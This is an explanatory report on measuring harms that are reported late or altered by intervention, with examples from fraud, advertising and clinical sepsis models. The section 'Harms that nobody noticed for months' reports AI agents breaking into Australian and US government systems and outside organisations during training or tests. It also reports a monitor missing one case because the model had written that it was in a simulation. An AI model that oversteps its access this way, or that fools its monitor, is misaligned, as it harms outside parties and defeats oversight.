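The simplest choice is a fixed waiting period. The operator ignores every request younger than, for example, 90 days, and counts only harms reported within 90 days for the rest. The payments company Stripe has waited 60 days for fraud labels. A 90-day wait misses a quarter of the harms in the example, but if delays are the same under both policies, it misses the same share under each, so the ratio of their harms is still right. However, an operator that needs a month of traffic under a new policy has to wait until four months after launch for a result, and by then fraudsters or the AI agents may have changed.

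Survival models can use data from recent requests as well as older ones. Statisticians developed them for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. A 30-day-old request with no recorded harm counts as harm-free through day 30, and its outcome after that is treated as unknown. Suppose the operator has followed 90,000 requests for 90 days and another 90,000 for 30 days. Both groups contribute to the estimate for the first 30 days, which is 360 harms in 180,000 requests, or 0.2%. Only the older group contributes to the estimate for the next 60 days, when another 158 harms appear among its 89,820 remaining requests. Combining the two periods gives a rate of about 0.375% by day 90. This assumes that the newer requests will cause late harms as often as the older ones did, and it gives no estimate beyond day 90.

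Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) models whether the event will happen and how long it will take. He wanted to predict conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that an advertiser hopes for, which could come up to a month after someone saw an advertisement. Applied to harm, the model gives each request with characteristics x a probability p(x) of causing harm and a rate λ(x) at which reports of such harms arrive. With an exponential delay, the likelihood of each record is

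harm reported after d days: p(x) × λ(x) × e^(−λ(x)d)

no harm reported by age t: 1 − p(x) + p(x) × e^(−λ(x)t)

The second line covers both harmless requests and requests whose harm nobody has reported yet. Chapelle sets p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) and λ(x) = e^(v·x), where w and v are lists of weights. The analyst chooses the weights that maximize the product of the likelihoods of all the records. In the example, the fitted model should give a 30-day-old request with no reported harm about a 0.3% chance of turning out harmful, since 270 unreported harms remain among 89,820 such requests.

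The model can be used on very recent data, but its estimates then depend heavily on the assumed shape of the delay. Suppose no request is more than 30 days old, and one cohort has 180 reports by day 30. Under an exponential curve, a true rate of 0.5% implies about 101 reports by day 15, while a true rate of 0.3% with faster reporting implies about 114. The evaluator would be choosing between estimates of 450 and 270 total harms based on a difference of 13 reports, which a slight error in the assumed curve could easily produce.

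Real delays often don't follow an exponential curve. In an advertising dataset from the company Criteo, *MTL-MHOL* (2026) finds that the large majority of conversions come within a day of the first advertisement and the rest are spread thinly over 12 days. If 80% came on the first day, an exponential curve would leave fewer than 0.2% after day four. The paper divides the later conversions into days one to four, four to eight and eight to 12, and the numbers in each period are roughly comparable, so the share after day four must be much larger than 0.2%.

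Reweighting corrects how much each early label counts. A reported harm gets a weight of 1/F(t). A request without a reported harm gets a weight equal to the probability that it is harmless, (1 − p)/(1 − pF(t)). At 30 days in the example, each of the 180 reported harms counts as 2.5 and each of the other 89,820 requests as about 0.997, which restores the totals of 450 and 89,550. Reweighting lets a model train on requests that are only hours old. But if F(t) is 2%, each early report has a weight of 50, and a few unusual reports can dominate the result.

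| Method | Staleness | Variance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for complete labels | The newest usable request is 180 days old | Low, once enough old requests have accumulated | No harm appears after the wait |
| Survival model | Estimates of late harm come from older requests | Higher for late harms, because fewer requests have been followed that long | Newer requests will cause late harms as often as older ones |
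| Chapelle's joint model | Can use requests of any age | High when no request has a long follow-up | The delay curve has the right shape |
| Reweighting | Can use requests that are hours or days old | High when few harms are known | F(t) is right for each kind of request |

An evaluator who uses data from a model's training system should also check for duplicates. Some systems record each case as negative on arrival and add a positive copy if the event happens later, as *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes. The extra copies hardly affect the rate when harms are rare, but they leave harmful requests in the data under both labels.

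### What recent work in advertising adds

Advertisers have tested these methods far more than operators of AI safeguards have. Li and colleagues compared ten existing methods with their own on two datasets. They used log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities, to compare a simple model trained on labels taken an hour after each click with one trained on complete 30-day labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models each method closed.

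| Method | Criteo data, 22.7% of clicks convert | Industrial data, 0.64% of clicks convert |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model | 24% | 5% |
| Reweighting, as Yasui and co-authors proposed in 2020 | 43% | 29% |
| MISS, a 2024 method that combines several waiting periods | 70% | 69% |
| TWICE | 90% | 90% |

The industrial data are more relevant here because conversions are almost as rare in them as harm is in the running example. TWICE uses recent clicks to update the probability of a conversion, and uses newly arrived conversions only to update the delay curve. It also accounts for how many conversions each earlier day's clicks were likely to produce, which avoids the error from growing traffic described above.

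Using separate delay curves also improved the results. On the industrial data, a version of TWICE with a single delay curve closed about 42% of the gap. Allowing the curve to vary with ten characteristics, such as the type of conversion and the device, raised this to 90%. Doubling the number of characteristics raised it only to 92%.

In a live test on the video app Kwai, the existing reweighting model predicted 3.9% fewer conversions than eventually happened, and TWICE predicted 1.0% fewer. The test ran for eight days on 10% of traffic. Even with a good model of the delay, the team waited until every click had passed its 30-day window and the labels were complete before calculating the results and judging whether to adopt it.

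These results come from researchers testing their own method, and advertisers have much more data. The industrial dataset contains about 1.1 million conversions, compared with 450 harms in the example. An operator with a few hundred harms could estimate a few delay curves at most, and would probably do better by simply waiting or using a survival model.

### Using early signals in place of slow harms

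A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a slow one. A bank might use calls from worried customers during the first week to predict fraud that will be confirmed months later. An analyst can combine several surrogates in a surrogate index, a model that predicts the slow outcome from the early ones after being trained on old records that contain both.

Suppose 900 of the 90,000 requests in the old records led to a customer call, and 270 of those 900 turned out to be harmful. Another 180 harmful requests were among the 89,100 without a call. Under a new policy, only 450 of 90,000 similar requests lead to a call. The index predicts 450 × 30% = 135 harms with a call and about 181 without, for a total of 316, or 30% fewer than before.

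*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for such a prediction, following work by Athey and co-authors. First, no unrecorded factor in the experiment may influence both the choice of policy and the outcomes. Second, the early signals must satisfy surrogacy, which Prentice defined in 1989. This means that knowing which policy applied adds nothing to a prediction of harm based on the signals and the characteristics of the case. Third, the relation between the signals and the harm must be the same in the old data as in the new.

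A new policy can easily change the relationship between calls and harms. If the operator also began telling customers that it had checked each payment, calls might halve while harms stayed at 450, and the index would still predict 316. Or the policy might add harms without adding calls, by letting through a slow investment scam that victims don't question for months.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index can overstate the policy's long-term effect if an unrecorded factor affects both the early and the late outcomes. This can happen even if the policy affects the late outcomes only through the early ones. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the policy improves the early outcome and worsens the late one.

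Online platforms have the most experience with this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that such reversals are rare. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments. In 95% of them, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same at two weeks as at two months. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index after one month gave nearly the same estimate of a treatment's effect as 18 months of revenue.

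The exceptions are more worrying for a safety policy. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality filters. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and about 0.4% more posts and other items appeared on their screens, but after two years they were less active. The filters against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements mattered most. The experiment measured activity, not harm, but in this case loosening safeguards looked good early and bad later. Sigerson and colleagues also say that the early version of an outcome can be a poor guide when the outcome is a rare, one-off event, as most serious harms are.

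The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to surrogates learned from ordinary records. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, estimates from ordinary records sometimes had the wrong sign. But learning a surrogate from experiments requires many long-running experiments. Few platforms have these, and an operator that changes its safeguard twice a year will not have them.

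### Harms that nobody noticed for months

All these methods work best when harms are discovered at a predictable pace. In 2026, several incidents involving AI agents went unnoticed until the agents' developers searched their own records. The models were being trained or tested without the safeguards that public products usually have, so the incidents don't show how often those safeguards fail, but they do show how long discovery can take.

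In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal | 0 |
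| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

The length of the delay therefore depends on whose records an evaluator uses. An evaluator who waited 60 days could have found this incident in OpenAI's records but not in the agency's. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

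OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review also found access to three other Australian agencies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told one of them on 10 September, another on 18 September and the last on 24 September. An evaluator who relied on reports from the agencies would have mistaken the order in which OpenAI emailed them for a difference in how quickly harms appear. The count was also still rising in late September, when OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and expected its review to take months (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*).

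Anthropic also took months to discover some incidents in its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations because a supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three the next day, told the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

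Before 23 July, the records contained no reported harms from these tests, so dividing the count by any F(t) would still have given zero. The next day, three incidents appeared together, regardless of when each had happened. A delay curve fitted to them would mostly reflect when Anthropic decided to look.

Anthropic's July scan of about 141,000 test runs also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic identified only in August. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so even a 180-day waiting period would have ended before Anthropic found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

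When an operator has to search for harms to discover them, a fair comparison of two policies requires searching both policies' records with the same tools, as well as giving both the same outcome window. If the operator uses a better monitor only on the newer policy's records, that policy may look more dangerous just because the operator finds more of its harms.

Even a complete search can miss harms if the monitor misclassifies them. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed one of the four incidents. In that incident, its Mythos 5 model uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the harm as not real. Dividing by F(t) would not account for such a case, because it corrects only for harms that somebody will eventually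 report.

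## Clinical outcomes that treatment has already changed

Hospitals usually learn what happened to a patient within days or weeks, so missing and late labels are less of a problem for them than for banks. But treatment can change the outcome after the prediction is made. Suppose an alert warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never becomes septic. The hospital's outcome label is complete and accurate, but it records what happened with antibiotics. To judge the alert, the hospital would need to know what would have happened without them.

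Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. A decision can even make the label and the outcome people care about change in opposite directions. Enrolling somebody in a treatment programme can improve their health while raising their medical costs, so an analyst who used cost as a label for poor health would conclude that the programme made them sicker.

### How a useful alert comes to look wrong

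Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 80 of the 100 who would deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations. As in the card-fraud study, the AUC measures how well the model ranks cases, with ties counted as half.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
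|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| All deteriorations | 100 | 40 |
| Alerts that seem correct | 80% | 20% |
| Deteriorations that the model had flagged | 80% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The model and the patients are the same in both columns. The alerts prevented 60 deteriorations, but scoring them against the recorded outcomes counts all 60 as false alarms. The more effective the treatment, the more alerts look false, and if it worked every time, they all would. If doctors ignored the alerts, the model would still score 80%, but no patient would benefit. A hospital that switched the alerts off because four in five seemed wrong would have 60 more deteriorations among the next 1,000 patients.

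The same thing can happen outside medicine. If a monitor warns a user about an AI agent's command and the user edits the command before approving it, the log will show a warning followed by no harm.

### How a harmful model comes to look right

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe the reverse case with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, it decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours mean shorter survival, so the centre stops treating those patients. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn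 the treatment from the patients it was helping.

In a hypothetical example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. When the model's predictions lead clinicians to withhold radiotherapy from the fast group, survival in that group drops to 20%. As a result, 100 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, the same as that of the alert that prevented 60 deteriorations.

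Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. A hospital has two groups of patients and used to treat either everyone or no one. It now treats only the group that the model scores above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays level or rises after deployment. If the hospital treats the patients with a good predicted outcome, and treatment doesn't worsen the outcome in either group, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling. If the hospital used to treat everyone, and the group that loses treatment was benefiting from it, deploying the model also harms that group.

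The condition doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so a hospital can validate a model thoroughly before deployment, see good accuracy again afterwards, and still have made its patients worse off.

Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so a change in AUC reveals whether the two groups' outcomes moved apart or closer together. With knowledge of the earlier practice, that is enough to tell harm from benefit:

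| Who gets treated under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

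Few hospitals fit these rows, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model is deployed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at a model deployed without a proper test. In their simulations, AUC rose for some harmful models even without extreme treatment effects, in some cases by more than 0.1.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, is no more reliable. In the alert example, the model correctly gave flagged patients an 80% risk before anyone acted, but only 20% deteriorated afterwards. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, treatment either doesn't change or has no effect on outcomes. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed any outcomes.

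Doctors sometimes treat patients with a poor prognosis less aggressively. Prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare such patients treatment that seems futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* shows how a mistake could then persist, using a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. These might include people who have had stem-cell transplants, whose survival may then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out.

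### What the Epic sepsis model knew before doctors acted

Treatment can also distort an evaluation by giving the model information. The best-studied case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model's first version predicted sepsis before clinicians began to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

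The model scored each patient every 20 minutes, and a score of six or more triggered an alert. For each stay, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the time of the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
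|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians were acting | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor had already reached the diagnosis. Researchers call this label leakage, and it makes a model look better than it is, whereas successful treatment makes it look worse.

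Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off earlier. Predicting sooner is harder for any model, which could account for more than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62. Using each patient's highest score might also help explain why the Epic model's result was below chance, because patients without sepsis often had much longer to reach a high score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours.

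The method also does not solve the original problem. If a doctor prevented sepsis by treating a patient early, that stay counts as one without sepsis, and a correct early warning counts as a false alarm.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published on its benefits for patients. This claim concerns patient outcomes, which the Michigan study did not measure.

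### The second version of the model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system trains on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits to four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. The weakness that Kamran and colleagues found has largely gone, at least by this measure.

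Most alerts were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately, counting it as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, 2% to 4% of the high scores were correct.

Clinicians could see these alerts, and this may have affected the labels. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the label that makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy. They are somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model arrived. But alerts might have prevented some cases and added labels to others, leaving the total about the same. The hospitals had also used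 the old model's alerts, so the earlier rate is not a baseline without alerts.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running the new version of the model without showing its scores to clinicians, so its predictions could not influence care. It scored patients in 198,494 visits at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis it was trained to predict, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two others.

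Dutta and colleagues then repeated the Michigan test and reported no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their figures support this for blood cultures and antibiotics. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC on the main definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. An AUC of 0.75 is still far above chance, but the drop suggests that some of the model's accuracy comes from scores produced after a clinician has started to worry.

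### Life support and recovery after cardiac arrest

Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody can ever learn whether that patient would have woken.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients treated at one US hospital between 2010 and 2022. They call 1,068 of these certain cases because the outcome was clear: 726 woke and left hospital alive, and 342 remained severely impaired or died by neurological criteria. The other 1,429 are uncertain cases. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them, and the other 562 had organ failure or another arrest before doctors could tell whether they would wake. If nothing is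 assumed about the uncertain cases, the share of all patients who would have recovered under continued treatment could be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

Researchers have often labelled every uncertain case as a failure to recover. A model trained that way mostly learns to predict when doctors give up on a patient. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* explains why doctors cannot learn from the deaths which of their pessimistic predictions were wrong. Some patients would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how they died, while others would otherwise have lived, and the records look the same for both groups.

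Shen and colleagues instead used experts' guesses collected in an earlier clinical study. Three to five experts read an anonymised summary of each uncertain case and judged how likely the patient would have been to wake and survive to discharge if life support had continued. They chose from seven answers, ranging from no chance to more than 50%. The researchers gave each answer the highest probability in its range, or 75% for the top answer, and averaged these for each patient. For example, answers of "up to 1%", "1 to 5%" and "5 to 10%" would average 5.3%. Most answers were 1% or lower.

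The researchers then trained models with different weights on these guesses. For cases where the outcome was certain, they judged accuracy partly by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). For uncertain cases, they could measure only the average gap between the model's predictions and the experts' guesses.

| Model | AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Gap from experts, uncertain cases |
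|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Some weight on experts' guesses | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts' guesses | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The model trained on observed outcomes predicted far better chances of recovery for uncertain patients than the experts did. In its training group, 68% recovered, partly because doctors had kept treating the patients who looked likely to recover. The AUC barely changes between the models, so an evaluator who looked only at how they rank the certain cases would miss this difference.

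The model that gave heavy weight to the experts' guesses agreed with them but predicted poorly for patients whose outcomes were certain. Its Brier score for these patients was about twice the 0.218 that a model would get by giving each of them the same 68% chance of recovery. It lowered nearly everyone's predicted chances, including those of patients who did recover. It also gave very low chances to patients whom every expert had put above 1%. This could matter because small differences near 1% can influence whether a family continues treatment.

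Expert guesses cannot show which of these models is right about the uncertain cases. Shen and colleagues treat the guesses as evidence of what experts believe, so a smaller gap between a model's predictions and the experts' estimates shows only that the two agree more closely. The experts may have learned their pessimism in hospitals that withdraw life support from most such patients, and so may have rarely seen the outcome they were estimating. Asking them to judge cases with known outcomes, without revealing those outcomes, would test their skill, but only on patients whom doctors had continued to treat. Part of the gap may also exist because the models used only nine facts about each patient, while the summaries may have included more.

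### Comparing the remedies

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by changing what the model predicts. A prediction-under-intervention model estimates risk under a stated treatment, whereas most models estimate it under whatever care earlier patients received. In the alert example, it would estimate flagged patients' risk at 80% without treatment and 20% with it. At the cancer centre, it would have shown that radiotherapy raised survival by 20 percentage points in patients with fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models for treatment decisions, but the models need data from large randomised trials or from records that contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

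Evaluating only the predictions made before treatment is much easier, since the hospital already has the timestamps. This shows whether clinicians could have learned something from the model that they had not yet acted on, but not whether acting sooner would have helped. Later treatment also still affects the outcome. Running the model without showing clinicians its alerts removes the alerts' influence on outcomes, but not the influence of ordinary care.

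Adjusting for treatment means using matching or weighting to compare treated and untreated patients with similar records. Suppose doctors leave 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated because they look well at the bedside, and eight of the 20 deteriorate. Among the other 80, 72 would have deteriorated without treatment, but only 18 do. The records show a risk of 40% without treatment and 22.5% with it. An analyst who applied the 40% risk to the treated patients would estimate that treatment prevented 14 deteriorations, when it prevented 54. Matching on the model's score does not help if all 100 patients have the same score, because the doctors' bedside impressions were not recorded. Shen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind this adjustment especially hard to defend after cardiac arrest, where the doctor's view of the prognosis helps determine whether anyone sees the outcome.

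*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This would reduce the feedback from a model's own predictions. But the outcomes that keep their full weight would come disproportionately from patients whom doctors chose to keep treating, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

Randomising the alert requires none of these assumptions about doctors' reasons. Suppose the hospital showed the alert for a random 50 of the 100 flagged patients and hid it for the other 50. About 10 patients would deteriorate in the first group and about 40 in the second. The difference estimates the effect of the alert, and the second group's outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. In a real hospital, some patients in the second group would get treatment anyway, so the trial would compare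 the alert with usual care. Doctors who see alerts for some patients may also start treating others differently. To limit this, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### What trials of alerts have found

Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces an alert is a weak substitute for a trial. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, studied one health system that made Epic's model visible to clinicians in August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% predicted by models trained on earlier records. Kamran and colleagues note that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United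 States. If the alert alone had reduced deaths by a third, it would have had to prevent nearly all the deaths involving sepsis. Changes in the patients or in other care probably explain at least part of the difference.

Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, using the first version of Epic's model. They assigned 598 patients either to standard care alone or to standard care plus a flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients in the flag group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the standard care group.

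This was a small trial at one site, and it can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist's involvement. But it suggests that an alert can help even if it adds little to what doctors already suspect. A doctor who has ordered a lactate test may not yet have given antibiotics, and a reminder can shorten the delay. The poor result in Michigan weakens the case for the first version as an early warning, but it doesn't prove that version was useless.

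An accurate alert can also fail to help. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested a pop-up that appeared when a patient's blood tests already met the criteria for kidney injury, so false alarms were hardly an issue. Among 6,030 patients randomised at six hospitals, 21.3% of the alert group died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% under usual care. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care. The researchers found no change in care that explained the extra deaths. Those two hospitals contributed only 765 patients, so chance may account for part of the difference.

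## Letting a random share of blocked actions through

The operator of a safeguard can let through a small random share of the actions it would normally block and observe what happens. This produces the missing outcome labels for blocked cases, but it also allows some harm that the safeguard would have prevented. In contrast, when a hospital hides an alert from some patients at random, those patients still get ordinary care.

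### Why one released case stands for twenty

Suppose the operator in the running example is considering the laxer policy, which would release the 2,000 lowest-scored requests that the current policy blocks. As a test, the operator releases each of them with a probability of 0.05. About 100 go through, and about 10 of those cause harm. Each request had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so each observed harm stands for 20, and the operator estimates that the laxer policy would add about 10 × 20 = 200 harms.

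This method is called inverse-probability weighting. The operator divides each observed outcome by the release probability, the known chance with which the system lets through a case that it would have blocked:

estimated harms = Σ Yᵢ ÷ pᵢ, summed over the released cases

Here pᵢ is the probability that the operator releases request i, and Yᵢ is 1 if harm followed and 0 if not. A request that would cause harm adds 1/pᵢ to the total if it is released, which happens with probability pᵢ, and nothing otherwise. On average it adds pᵢ × 1/pᵢ = 1, which is what it would add if every request had a label. A harmless request adds nothing either way. The estimate is therefore right on average if the operator knows every release probability and none is zero.

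This argument works regardless of why the classifier blocked the requests or what the log leaves out, because chance alone decides which of the 2,000 requests go ahead. Reviewers don't approve requests at random, which is why the 2% harm rate among the requests they approved led to a prediction of only 40 extra harms.

### How far off the estimate can be

The estimate is right on average, but a single draw can be well off. A harmful request adds 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the variance of what it adds is p × (1/p)² − 1, or (1 − p)/p. If there are H harmful requests and the operator decides on each one independently, the variances add up:

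standard error = √(H × (1 − p) ÷ p)

With 200 harmful requests and a release probability of 0.05, this is √(200 × 19), or about 62. The operator doesn't know H but can use its estimate of H instead.

| Release probability | Requests released | Harms caused by the test | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 141 |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 62 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 42 |
| 20% | 400 | 40 | 28 |
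| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 14 |

Releasing 5% of blocked actions gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80 to 320 harms. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 10, 40 and 2,000 harms that the evaluator would have predicted from the three substitute rates discussed earlier. It includes the 150 predicted from the allowed requests with the closest scores.

The formula is unreliable when there are very few harms. If none of the 100 released requests caused harm, the estimate and its standard error would both be zero. But a true harm rate of 3% would produce no harms in 100 releases about one time in 20, so the 2,000 requests could still contain around 60 harms.

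Late labels also make the estimate less precise. If people report only 40% of harms within 30 days, the operator will know of four of the 10 harms by then, and each will stand for 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4) = 50 harms. The standard error will be about 99 harms.

### How Stripe came to release payments it would have blocked

The payments company Stripe faced this problem when it replaced its fraud model. In a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Michael Manapat explained why a model that blocks fraud makes its successor harder to train and test. He gave a fuller account in a 2018 talk with the same title.

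Manapat tells the story with illustrative dates. At the end of 2013, Stripe trains a model on payments from January to September and tests it on October's. It leaves out the most recent 60 days because cardholders need time to notice and dispute a payment. The model does well, and Stripe starts blocking every payment with a score above 50. Soon a business complains that Stripe is blocking good customers, and the team wants to know what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70. It can't tell, because it blocked the payments that scored between 50 and 70 and has no outcomes for them.

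A year later, the team trains a new model with the same method, features and amount of data. It performs much worse, first in testing and then in production. The first model had spent the year blocking the fraud it could recognise, so the new one learned mainly from the fraud that had slipped past. Manapat agrees that fraudsters also adapt but says this was not the reason for so large a drop. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another Stripe speaker, Leela Senthil Nathan, warned that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the kinds of fraud missing from their training data.

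Stripe's simplest remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with a million payments, using numbers he calls fake. Stripe allows the 900,000 payments that score below 50, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. It would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50, but it releases 5,000 of them, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 payments that scored above 50, so the model caught an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a detection rate (recall) of 0.89. Without this weighting, an analyst would count 4,000 of 14,000 known frauds and report 0.29.

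By the formula above, the standard error of the estimate of 80,000 is about 1,200, or 1.5%, compared with 31% in the running example. A company with this many blocked payments can get a precise estimate from a 5% release, but here the release would let through 4,000 frauds.

The same weights correct the training data. Each released payment counts 20 times, whether or not it was fraudulent, and each payment that Stripe would have allowed anyway counts once.

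### Lower release probabilities for higher scores

Releasing the same 5% of payments at every score above the threshold wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Releasing a payment with a score of 100 will probably cause a loss, and the team will learn little from it, whereas a payment with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises. In his example, the probability is 0.3 at a score of 55 and 0.2 at 65, and it might be only 0.001 or 0.0001 at 100.

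Each released payment then has its own weight. Manapat works through a table of four payments that went ahead:

| Score | Probability of going ahead | Weight | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |

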